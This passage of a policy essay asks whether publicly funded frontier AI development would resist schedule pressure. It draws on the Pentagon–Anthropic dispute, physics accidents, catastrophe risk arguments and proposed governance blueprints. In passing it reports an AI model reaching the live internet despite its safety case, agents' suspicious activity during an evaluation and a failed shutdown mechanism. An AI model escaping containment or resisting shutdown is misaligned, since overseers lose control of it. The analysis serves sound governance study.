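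He reasoned that military AI is a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which could mean either that a model behaves as intended or that different offices agree. Either way, officials have to accept some risk to save time.

Under the memo, officials must also measure how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions. Project funding will depend mainly on these figures. Measuring the benefit to missions is sensible, but usage is easier to count, and a similar figure misled OpenAI about GPT-4o. A project manager who needs high usage to keep a budget has much the same incentive as a manager at a company that needs subscribers.

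The Pentagon's strategy does not require anyone to skip a safety test, and the Barrier Removal Board can't waive laws. The 30-day deadline for installing a model starts only after its public release, so other users will have found some of its faults by then. But military use requires different tests from consumer use, and testers have to fit them into the same month as the security checks and installation. The Pentagon mostly buys its frontier models, so it can't make a company release one early. Hegseth's successors might be able to force an early release if the government owned the developer.

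### Two limits on Claude

The memo also required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". That put the Pentagon in conflict with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and it had an agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on Claude's use. The company agreed to drop all but two, which barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that operate without human control.

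In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He said frontier models were not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets by themselves, and could endanger soldiers as well as civilians. Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable, but the department had not accepted. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

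Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, argued that the Pentagon could not know in advance what it would need. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports his example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a human operator to pick out the target. By his account, Anthropic offered exceptions for that case and for drone swarms, but he did not want to negotiate one for every future weapon. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* quotes another official as saying that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception". Anthropic disputes parts of Michael's account.

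Democratic accountability is also an argument for the Pentagon's side. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither can vote out a company's chief executive. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and that it was free to choose another supplier.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The label would treat Claude as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every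 federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth then announced the supply chain label.

In the Pentagon's formal reasons, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or see how the Pentagon used it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

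The government had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, and on 25 September a Washington appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent uses the contract allowed, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also took seriously the danger of an overly restricted model shutting down in the middle of an operation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by mid-November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that it probably will agree to.

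Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Giving in would therefore have served its commercial interest, at least in the short term, but it kept the limits. Its rivals weakened its position. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and in May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

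The head of a state laboratory could have raised the same objections to autonomous weapons, but the president could probably have replaced that person without a lawsuit. Congress could protect limits on such weapons by writing them into law, and those limits would then have more democratic authority than limits in a company's contract.

### Blame for delay and blame for harm

Officials who approve a dangerous product take the blame for the injuries it causes. They can also be blamed for delaying a product that would have helped people, but in ordinary times few people notice those who went without it, so agencies tend to be too cautious.

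An emergency can lead a normally cautious agency to approve a risky product. Suppose the head of an agency sees a 5% chance that a new product will cause a scandal, which would bring 100 units of blame. The expected blame from approving it is 5 units. In a quiet year, waiting three months to test it might bring 2 units, so the agency waits. If people are dying every day and the president is complaining on television, waiting might bring 20, so the agency approves the product even though it is as dangerous as before.

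Approving quickly can be the right decision. In an epidemic, delay leads to more deaths as well as more blame, and the approaching polio season was a real reason to hurry in 1955. The danger is greater when officials face more blame for waiting but waiting does no more harm than before. The Republican convention made it more awkward for the FDA to delay authorizing plasma, but it did not make Covid patients need plasma sooner.

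Mistakes made in a hurry can also take years to correct. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes how the FDA gave early approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011 and withdrew it only in 2023, after a later trial found no meaningful benefit. The government can also be hasty in stopping a technology, as it was in June 2026, when it shut off Fable within hours.

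Judges can also weigh the risks differently in an emergency. In April the Washington court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

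Most emergencies in medicine end, and agencies can then return to their normal standards. Hegseth expects the AI race to last "for the foreseeable future" and told his staff to weigh risks as if they were at war. A public developer under those instructions would face more blame for delay than for harm throughout the race, unless an accident was bad enough to change the government's mind.

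## Do publicly funded science projects escape deadline and prestige pressure?

A public laboratory has nothing to sell, but it still depends on government funding. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. Managers of large projects know this can happen, so they want a visible result before the next budget vote. Political events and rivals also create deadlines. The Human Genome Project, for example, brought its schedule forward because of competition from a company. And scientists want to be first, because the second team to make a discovery gets much less credit.

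These pressures don't necessarily make a laboratory careless. Large physics projects are a good place to check whether they do, because investigators and insiders have publicly explained serious accidents or delays at several of them.

### A bomb test before Potsdam

The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, had a diplomatic deadline. President Truman was due to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, near Berlin, in July 1945, and he wanted to know by then whether the bomb worked. Henry Stimson, his secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Truman had postponed the conference to give the scientists more time. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, pressed the Los Alamos laboratory to hold the test before the conference opened. The laboratory tested the bomb on 16 July, the day before the conference began.

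The project's chief meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, had preferred dates later that week. Thunderstorms hit during the night before the test, and rain could have brought concentrated fallout down on people nearby. Groves and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, delayed the test about an hour and a half to let the storm pass, but did not postpone it to the dates Hubbard preferred. Fallout landed on ranches, and nobody had warned their owners.

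The evidence that politics set the date is strong. How much harm a few days' delay would have prevented is less clear, since the bomb would have produced fallout in any weather. The scientists were also working during a war, when delay could lead to more deaths.

### What NASA's inquiries found

The space shuttle program is a well-documented case of schedule pressure in a public agency. On 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch, killing seven astronauts. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against launching in the cold because the boosters' rubber seals might fail. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

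The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident devoted a chapter of its report to pressure on the shuttle programme. The pressure came from the flight rate NASA had promised over several years. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990, although it was already short of spare parts and training time. The commission found that NASA officials had decided to launch without outside intervention, and it rejected a popular story that the White House had wanted the launch to happen before the president's State of the Union address that evening.

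*Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, again killing seven people. Foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. NASA had promised to deliver a part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had handed out a screensaver that counted down to that date. The investigation board concluded that the schedule had influenced decisions, including the one to keep flying after foam struck a booster in October 2002.

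Profit played some part in the *Challenger* decision, because Thiokol wanted to keep its contract. But the customer it was trying to please was a public agency that wanted to launch.

### The Large Hadron Collider's accident

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, collides two beams of protons in a 27-kilometre ring. Its magnets carry huge currents without resistance as long as liquid helium keeps them cold. On 10 September 2008, CERN sent the first beam around the ring in front of more than 250 journalists. Nine days later, an accident wrecked about 750 metres of the ring and shut the machine down for more than a year.

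CERN celebrated the first beam in its Large Hadron Collider before it had finished testing the magnets. *LHC Status Report* (Evans, 2008) quotes the laboratory's interim inquiry, which found that engineers had tested the main circuits in seven of the ring's eight sectors at 9,300 amps before the first beam. They had tested the last sector only to 7,000 amps. On 19 September, as they raised the current in that sector, a badly soldered joint between two magnets failed at 8,700 amps. An electric arc burst the helium vessel, and the escaping gas pushed magnets weighing tens of tonnes out of position.

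The joint failed during a test that used far more current than the first beams needed, and there was no beam in the machine at the time. If CERN had finished its tests before 10 September, the joint would presumably have failed then and done the same damage. The sequence of events therefore doesn't support the conclusion that CERN started too early because the media were coming.

Lucio Rossi, who was in charge of the magnets, provides better evidence of haste. His paper *Superconductivity* (2009) lists several other faults that engineers had found earlier in 2008, including a "serious fault" in the support of some electrical connections. They left these until after the first run because there was "not enough time" to deal with them before the beam. The schedule therefore did affect which known problems CERN fixed first. But none of these faults caused the accident, and for one of them the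 engineers had capped the current at a lower level as a precaution.

Rossi blames the accident on poor design and weak quality control. The protection system reacted only to voltages more than 100 times what the bad joint produced, and the relief valves could handle only about a tenth of the escaping helium. The day before the accident, at 7,000 amps, sensors had recorded a temperature rise of 0.04 degrees near the joint, but the engineers recognised it as a warning only afterwards.

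Jim Strait, a physicist at the American laboratory Fermilab, thought the joint's design had made installation easy at the expense of strength, according to a *Nature* article reprinted in *Difetti di progetto hanno causato l'incidente all'LHC?* (Cappellini, 2010). Rossi thought a solder with a lower melting point would have avoided one of the problems. In the same article, Lyn Evans, who had led the project, said CERN had rejected that solder because the lead in it could have harmed workers.

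CERN's first public account was more flattering. That October, CERN (2008) said that the safety systems had "performed as expected", but admitted that the valves could not contain the pressure. The claim is fair with regard to people's safety, since nobody was hurt, and *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) credits the rules that kept staff out of the tunnel during such tests. Rossi was also free to publish a detailed criticism of his employer within about a year, which a company's engineer could seldom do.

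### Restarting at half energy

CERN then had to decide how soon to restart and at what energy. It had designed the LHC for an energy of 7 tera-electronvolts (TeV) per beam, and in June 2009 it still planned to restart at 5 TeV, according to *LHC* (2009). Then its engineers found more bad joints. *The First Year of the Large Hadron Collider* (Herten, 2011) reports that most joints were poor and that repairing them all would have taken another year. Managers chose to repair only the worst and run at 3.5 TeV, where the current was low enough for the rest to be safe.

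CERN made this cautious decision even though Fermilab's older collider was also searching for the Higgs boson, the particle physicists most wanted to find. But CERN's caution had limits. Rossi wrote that the full repair would come only after the machine had produced enough data "to satisfy the high energy physicists". After more measurements, CERN raised the energy to 4 TeV and discovered the Higgs boson in July 2012. It then shut the machine down and repaired all the joints before raising the energy further. *LHC operation and the High-Luminosity LHC upgrade project* (2025) reports that the LHC resumed operation in 2015.

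CERN could compromise by running its collider at half the design energy, where it was still useful. An AI developer that had doubts about a model could similarly run it with fewer tools and permissions while looking for the fault. That would work only if the developer knew what level of access was safe, as CERN knew what energy was safe after experiments with a deliberately weakened joint.

### Projects that survived being late

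The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 lasers at a tiny capsule of hydrogen. Its main goal was ignition, in which the hydrogen releases more energy through fusion than the lasers deliver. The facility belongs to the US Department of Energy, which had promised ignition by the end of September 2012. The facility missed that deadline, and some physicists complained that the rush to meet it had left too little time for experiments to find out what was going wrong. Congress demanded an explanation but kept funding the facility. It achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy.

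A private company that was ten years late with its only product would probably have gone bankrupt. The missed deadline did no known harm to safety. It mostly harmed the science, and even the evidence for that comes more from physicists' complaints than from an official finding.

ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France, is even later. When its members signed the founding agreement in 2006, they expected it to start in about ten years. A management review in 2013 called for a realistic schedule, and the organisation later settled on a 2025 start. In 2023 its new director, Pietro Barabaschi, said that 2025 had never been realistic. The organisation now plans to begin research in 2034 and to use the reactor's full fuel in 2039.

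In January 2022, France's nuclear safety authority stopped ITER from welding the sections of its reactor vessel together. It wanted answers about radiation shielding, the weight on the building's foundations and sections that did not fit properly. ITER still lowered the first section into place that May, but had to remove it for repairs in 2023. The official record shows that ITER was trying to assemble the reactor before settling important safety questions. A former ITER official also alleged that a climate of fear discouraged staff from raising problems, but that is one person's account and much weaker evidence.

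Both projects support the argument that public funding can continue through a long delay, but neither project's managers chose to wait for safety reasons. The National Ignition Facility was late because its capsules did not implode as well as simulations had predicted, and a regulator had to use its legal power to stop the welding at ITER. A public AI developer could keep its funding while it paused for years, but these cases don't show that its managers would choose to pause.

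### AI programmes with a calendar

Public AI programmes already have deadlines. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to speed up research. The order compares the mission's urgency with that of the Manhattan Project and counts its milestones in days:

| Days after the order | Date | What the department had to do |
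|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 | 22 July 2026 | Review what its automated laboratories can do |
| 270 | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version on one challenge |

The words "seek to" leave some room for delay, and the dates alone are not evidence that anyone has skipped a safeguard. The mission also mainly uses AI for science, so it gives only a rough idea of how a public frontier developer would behave. Still, the August deadline for a demonstration came from the president's order, not a customer. The order set it nine months after signing, regardless of technical difficulties.

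In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) describes how common it has become in Washington to compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Gibbons thinks the analogy is misdirecting policy and wants the government to have more time to deal with AI's dangers. Officials who model a project on the Manhattan Project are likely to copy its rushed pace as well as its budget.

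The Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that Trump announced in October 2026, has until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. This 120-day period began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force has commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and is setting up a system for companies to report incidents, but it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

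The task force doesn't build models, so a rushed decision could produce a bad policy but not an unsafe launch. Its deadline may improve safety, because companies are having accidents without a proper reporting system and every month of delay prolongs that. If it runs out of time, though, it may settle for whatever its members already agree on.

### A laboratory that judges its own catastrophe

When people asked whether a few physics experiments could destroy the world, the laboratories that wanted to run them chose the experts who answered. This is the closest parallel to an AI developer that must decide whether its next model could cause a catastrophe, but the laboratories had no product to sell.

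Before Trinity, scientists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Their analysis gave convincing reasons why it could not. But Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find no basis for that figure in the analysis. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had invented the figure and that it was far too high.

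The question came up again in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. The main worry was a hypothetical particle called a strangelet. If strangelets existed, had a negative charge and survived long enough, one might convert the nuclei around it into more strange matter until it consumed the Earth. Most physicists find the theoretical arguments against this convincing. Brookhaven asked four physicists to review the danger, and they also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

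The reviewers found comparable collisions on the Moon, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years. Under their most pessimistic assumptions, if the collider were going to produce one dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would already have produced about 10,000 on the Moon. The Moon still exists, so a catastrophe at the collider was unlikely. The reviewers wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error".

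Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out that the Moon's survival rules out only a large risk. If the collider had a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have produced about one on the Moon on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore compatible with a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, which is uncomfortably high.

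Multiplying each limit by the roughly six billion people then alive gives the expected number of deaths if the risk were as high as the limit allowed:

| Source of the limit | Highest chance of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven's reviewers, first version, most pessimistic case | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Brookhaven's reviewers, revised version, same case | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
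| A separate group of physicists, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

Kent says that these are upper limits and that the true risk may well be zero. He objects that the physicists treated the limits as reassuring by themselves. No government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. British rules on nuclear waste allowed no more than about a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a handful of people. Kent calculates that the same standard would require the risk of global catastrophe to be below one in a thousand trillion per year, even without counting future generations.

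That standard may be too strict because it ignores what people gain from science, as Kent partly concedes. Some people involved at Brookhaven and CERN proposed comparing the risk with that of a giant asteroid impact, perhaps one in a billion per year. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. More importantly, nobody had agreed on an acceptable risk beforehand, so the physicists set their own standard when they already wanted to run the experiment.

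After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed the reassuring phrases, said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, and relied on the theoretical arguments instead. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to approve the collider again on the basis of the revised case, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original report.

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) shows that American law leaves federal agencies to judge for themselves whether their experiments are safe enough, so outsiders have little power to challenge them. The government is immune from most lawsuits, and the law that allows people to sue it for damages exempts decisions of this kind. Damages would be useless after a global catastrophe anyway. Johnson notes that federal regulators, by contrast, often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million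 chance of killing a single person. By 2016 Brookhaven National Laboratory had upgraded its collider and extended the programme without a new safety assessment.

### CERN's second look

CERN had a panel of independent experts study the LHC's safety in 2003, then ordered a new review before the machine started in 2008. Four of the new review's five authors worked in CERN's own theory department. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) begins with cosmic rays, which hit the Earth at energies equal to or above the LHC's. Ellis and colleagues estimate that these collisions have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth, and about a billion on the Sun.

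There is an important difference between the two kinds of collision. A new particle made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC could be slow enough to stay. People worried especially about microscopic black holes. Ellis and colleagues answer in several steps:

1. Physicists expect any such black hole to evaporate almost immediately, though nobody has observed this process.
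2. If it did not evaporate, it would probably have an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which are still here.
3. If it were also neutral, cosmic rays would have made similar ones in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. The survival of these stars rules out any black hole that could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth.

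This is a much stronger case than the one Brookhaven first made, because a mistake in one step would not necessarily ruin the others. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) nevertheless criticises how CERN presented it. CERN described the 2008 review as a continuation of the 2003 report, but the report had relied on evaporation and the review used different arguments. The review also concluded that there was "no conceivable danger", although the scientific paper behind its argument about dense stars had found only that there was no significant risk. Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote that paper and was also a member of the review group. Replacing an argument with a better one is good science, but it is less reassuring when the same institution reaches the same conclusion each time and has already built the machine.

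### The chance that the argument is wrong

Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Numbers that small raise a problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out in a short formula. A safety report gives the chance of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full chance is

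*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(catastrophe if sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(catastrophe if flawed) × *P*(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which is almost all of the total risk and about a thousand times the report's figure.

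Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance that a paper has a serious flaw, partly because of how often journals retract papers. An influential study of Brookhaven's collider put the risk of catastrophe below one in 500 million per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

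In 2005, five years after Brookhaven started the collider, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected a flaw that the experts had missed in the safety arguments. The arguments relied on the Earth's survival as evidence, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

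In 1954, scientists at a government weapons laboratory expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of four to eight megatons. They were among the best in the world and knew that the stakes were high, but they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Fallout spread over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

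For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw. To stay within that limit, the chance of catastrophe if the argument were flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They conclude that nobody had justified a figure that low and that CERN's report should not be the final word.

This last step is the weakest part of their case. A mistake in the calculations about white dwarfs would not stop black holes from evaporating, so the chance of catastrophe given a flaw could easily be far below 0.15%. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but that would be almost as likely with a one-in-a-million risk as with no risk. They are still right that a laboratory should not quote a tiny probability without asking how likely it is to have made a mistake.

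That question matters more for AI, because the safety arguments are much less reliable. Physicists could draw on tested theories and billions of years of cosmic rays, but AI developers have no comparable natural evidence about frontier models. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares today's warnings about AI with those of the *Challenger* engineers, who also had no large trials to rely on and had to judge the danger from experience. It notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Developers' safety arguments have also failed in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI's safety case for a training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but the model did reach it.

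## Could a public developer be built to resist these pressures?

Supporters of public development can acknowledge most of the failures described so far and propose rules to prevent them. NASA promised a flight rate it couldn't sustain, so a public AI developer should not promise dates. Brookhaven chose the experts who judged its own experiment, so people the developer didn't choose should judge its models. Such rules help only if a government adopts them and keeps them when they become inconvenient.

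### Three blueprints

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the US government has already merged frontier development into one project, and takes no position on whether it should. The study announces four priorities but names only three. The project should keep testing how hard it is to make very capable models behave as intended, stay willing to give up on building them quickly, and plan from the start for what happens if it succeeds. Seven safety features follow:

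1. Technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a danger list.
2. Any of them can halt a training run, which resumes only after the team has made a safety case.
3. A board of technical experts can forbid the training or internal use of a model.
4. Auditors examine the safety work, while a separate team estimates the chance of a catastrophe.
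5. A separate office tracks foreign developers and plans for crises, such as a threat of war or the theft of the weights.
6. Another team develops ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
7. The project limits how much its own models may speed up its research.

The foreign-tracking office is separate because people who build AI have a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less careful. The limit on automated research exists because a 30-fold speed-up could require 30 times as many hours of human review.

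The main protection in Brundage's international project is the order of the work. His "5-4-5 Plan" aims first for the highest of five levels of security for the model weights, then the highest of four levels of safety, and only then the highest of five levels of capability. Before scaling up, the project would ask experts, governments and the public how much risk to accept, for example a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level. It would then move chips from safety research to capabilities. He expects progress to accelerate in this step, which he calls the most dangerous. However, he doesn't propose freezing capabilities during the first two steps, so the order sets priorities more than it restricts what members may do.

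The third blueprint is European. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes an institution for the €30–35 billion project that the Centre for Future Generations had proposed. A board of politicians from member countries would control it, two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians, and an executive director would run it day to day.

### Six protections

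| Feature | Pressure it addresses | Working precedent | How a government could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding fixed for years | Budget votes that reward visible results | CERN | Cut the money or leave the treaty |
| No promised delivery date | Going ahead because the date has come | No close one | Announce a date |
| Safety regulator outside the project | A developer judging its own risks | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Dismiss its members or change the law |
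| Separate release body with published criteria | Ministers and companies who want the model | Drug approval, in part | Rewrite the criteria |
| Protected dissent | Managers who ignore warnings to stay on schedule | The nuclear regulator's dissent process | Exempt the project or tolerate retaliation |
| International membership | National rivalry, and control by one government | CERN and Intelsat | Withdraw, or seize what is on its territory |

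CERN's members commit to paying for at least seven years, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. A treaty commitment is harder to abandon than a line in a national budget, because a government that stops paying breaks a promise to other governments. The project they propose would start with only three years of funding, and about €25 billion of it would go to data centres, whose chips last around four years. The project would therefore need another very large sum almost as soon as it was running well. They want long-term commitments, but they also plan to license models and rent out spare computing power.

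Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints instead of a delivery date. The board would vote before the main training run, after it, before internal use, and before giving a model more access to systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to make an evidence-based case that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make such a case for models much more capable than today's, and so expects pauses. Brundage thinks his project could also slow down, but only for as long as its lead over outsiders lasted. But no institutional rule can stop a president from promising voters a result by a certain year.

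An outside regulator could oversee a public developer, and the United States has two models for one. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in the late 1980s to oversee the nuclear weapons sites, which had gone without an outside regulator for decades. Its members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. The Department of Energy must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but it can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, makes binding rules. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a regulator that combines the board's expertise with the commission's power to make binding rules.

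Binding power matters more over a public developer than over a company, because regulators are reluctant to punish other public bodies. A board that must approve a training run before it starts doesn't have to punish anyone. But it would have less evidence to judge by than a nuclear regulator has. Reactor designers have to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, and nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

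A president can easily weaken such a body. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies from within. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. In June 2025 he also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Members of an AI board could expect to be dismissed too if they blocked a project the president cared about.

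The European plan has three levels of release. The project would publish the weights of its safer models, license riskier ones to approved companies, and run the most dangerous ones on its own servers, selling access through a new product team. Petropoulos and colleagues write that these sales could bring in more money than the research needs, and that the members might share the surplus. This is an awkward incentive, because the project would earn money most directly from its most dangerous models, which it would have the most reason to withhold.

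The politicians would make the major decisions about scaling and release, and the experts would only advise. Petropoulos and colleagues defend this by arguing that AI is political anyway, and that a board that only looked neutral would invite covert influence. This arrangement lets voters see who is responsible, but it also gives the decisions to the people most likely to want an announcement. Hastings-Woodhouse would leave technical safety to the experts and strategy to the politicians, but admits that the two overlap.

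Voting rules could protect against haste. On a board of ten members with equal votes, requiring seven votes to release a model lets any four members stop it, while requiring seven to block a release lets any four force it through. Both blueprints require a supermajority to go ahead, which is the safer choice because nobody can recall weights once they are released. Published criteria would also help, as they helped the FDA in 2020. Petropoulos and colleagues want the project to set its danger thresholds in advance, though the political board could still amend them.

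**Dissent.** At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a safety decision can take the matter to a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a version in which a representative can speak for the employee, who stays anonymous and can appeal. Junior staff could also stop a training run immediately, much as Toyota workers can stop the production line, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, partly to guard against sabotage.

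This might have helped OpenAI in June 2026, when staff noticed its agents' suspicious activity but let the evaluation continue. One worried person could have stopped the evaluation. It would have done less in September, when the shutdown mechanism failed. Legal protection is also uncertain, because American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for a risk that experts still argue about. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

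**International membership.** In the European plan, full members could vote and use the most sensitive models, while partial members would have access only to less sensitive work. The founders would include the UK, Switzerland and Canada as well as EU countries, and members could suspend or expel a country that misused the technology. This would make it difficult for one government to rush a model out. But neither the United States nor China would belong, so the rivalry between them, which is the most important one, would continue.

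Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies. He ranks it against a private project and a purely national one:

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
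| Peaceful | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

These are one researcher's judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate. He expects a national project to be safer than a private one but worse on racing, peace and misuse. His closest precedent for the allied project is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with its allies and a private contractor. The F-35 became notorious for delays and extra costs.

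Forethought has a design that might appeal more to Washington, because the United States would run the project from day to day and the other members would have a say in only a small number of decisions. The design is modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Member countries owned shares in Intelsat, and their votes depended on how much they invested and used the system. The United States dominated at first, but other countries gained influence over time. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. Intelsat also shows that such arrangements can end, since it became a private company in 2001.

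### What would hold the rules in place?

Forethought's earlier note on merging the western developers raises an objection that applies to all these protections: they would depend on policy, which a government can reverse, whereas competing companies share their models because they need customers. Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring the checks once it had become enormously powerful.

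The objection is stronger for seizures of power than for accidents. Competition forces companies to give outsiders access, which makes it harder for one group to take control, but it also often pushes companies to cut testing short. A single project with weak checks would therefore be worse than today's market at preventing a seizure of power, but not necessarily worse at preventing accidents.

Forethought also offers the best answer. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that democratic countries in a coalition would probably insist on checks because each would fear losing power to the others. The checks would then depend on the members' self-interest, much as a company's behaviour depends on its need for customers.

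This works only while the members can hurt a partner that breaks the rules. Belfield points out that American developers depend on chip-making equipment from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan. Allies could withhold these, though some rely on American military protection and might not dare.

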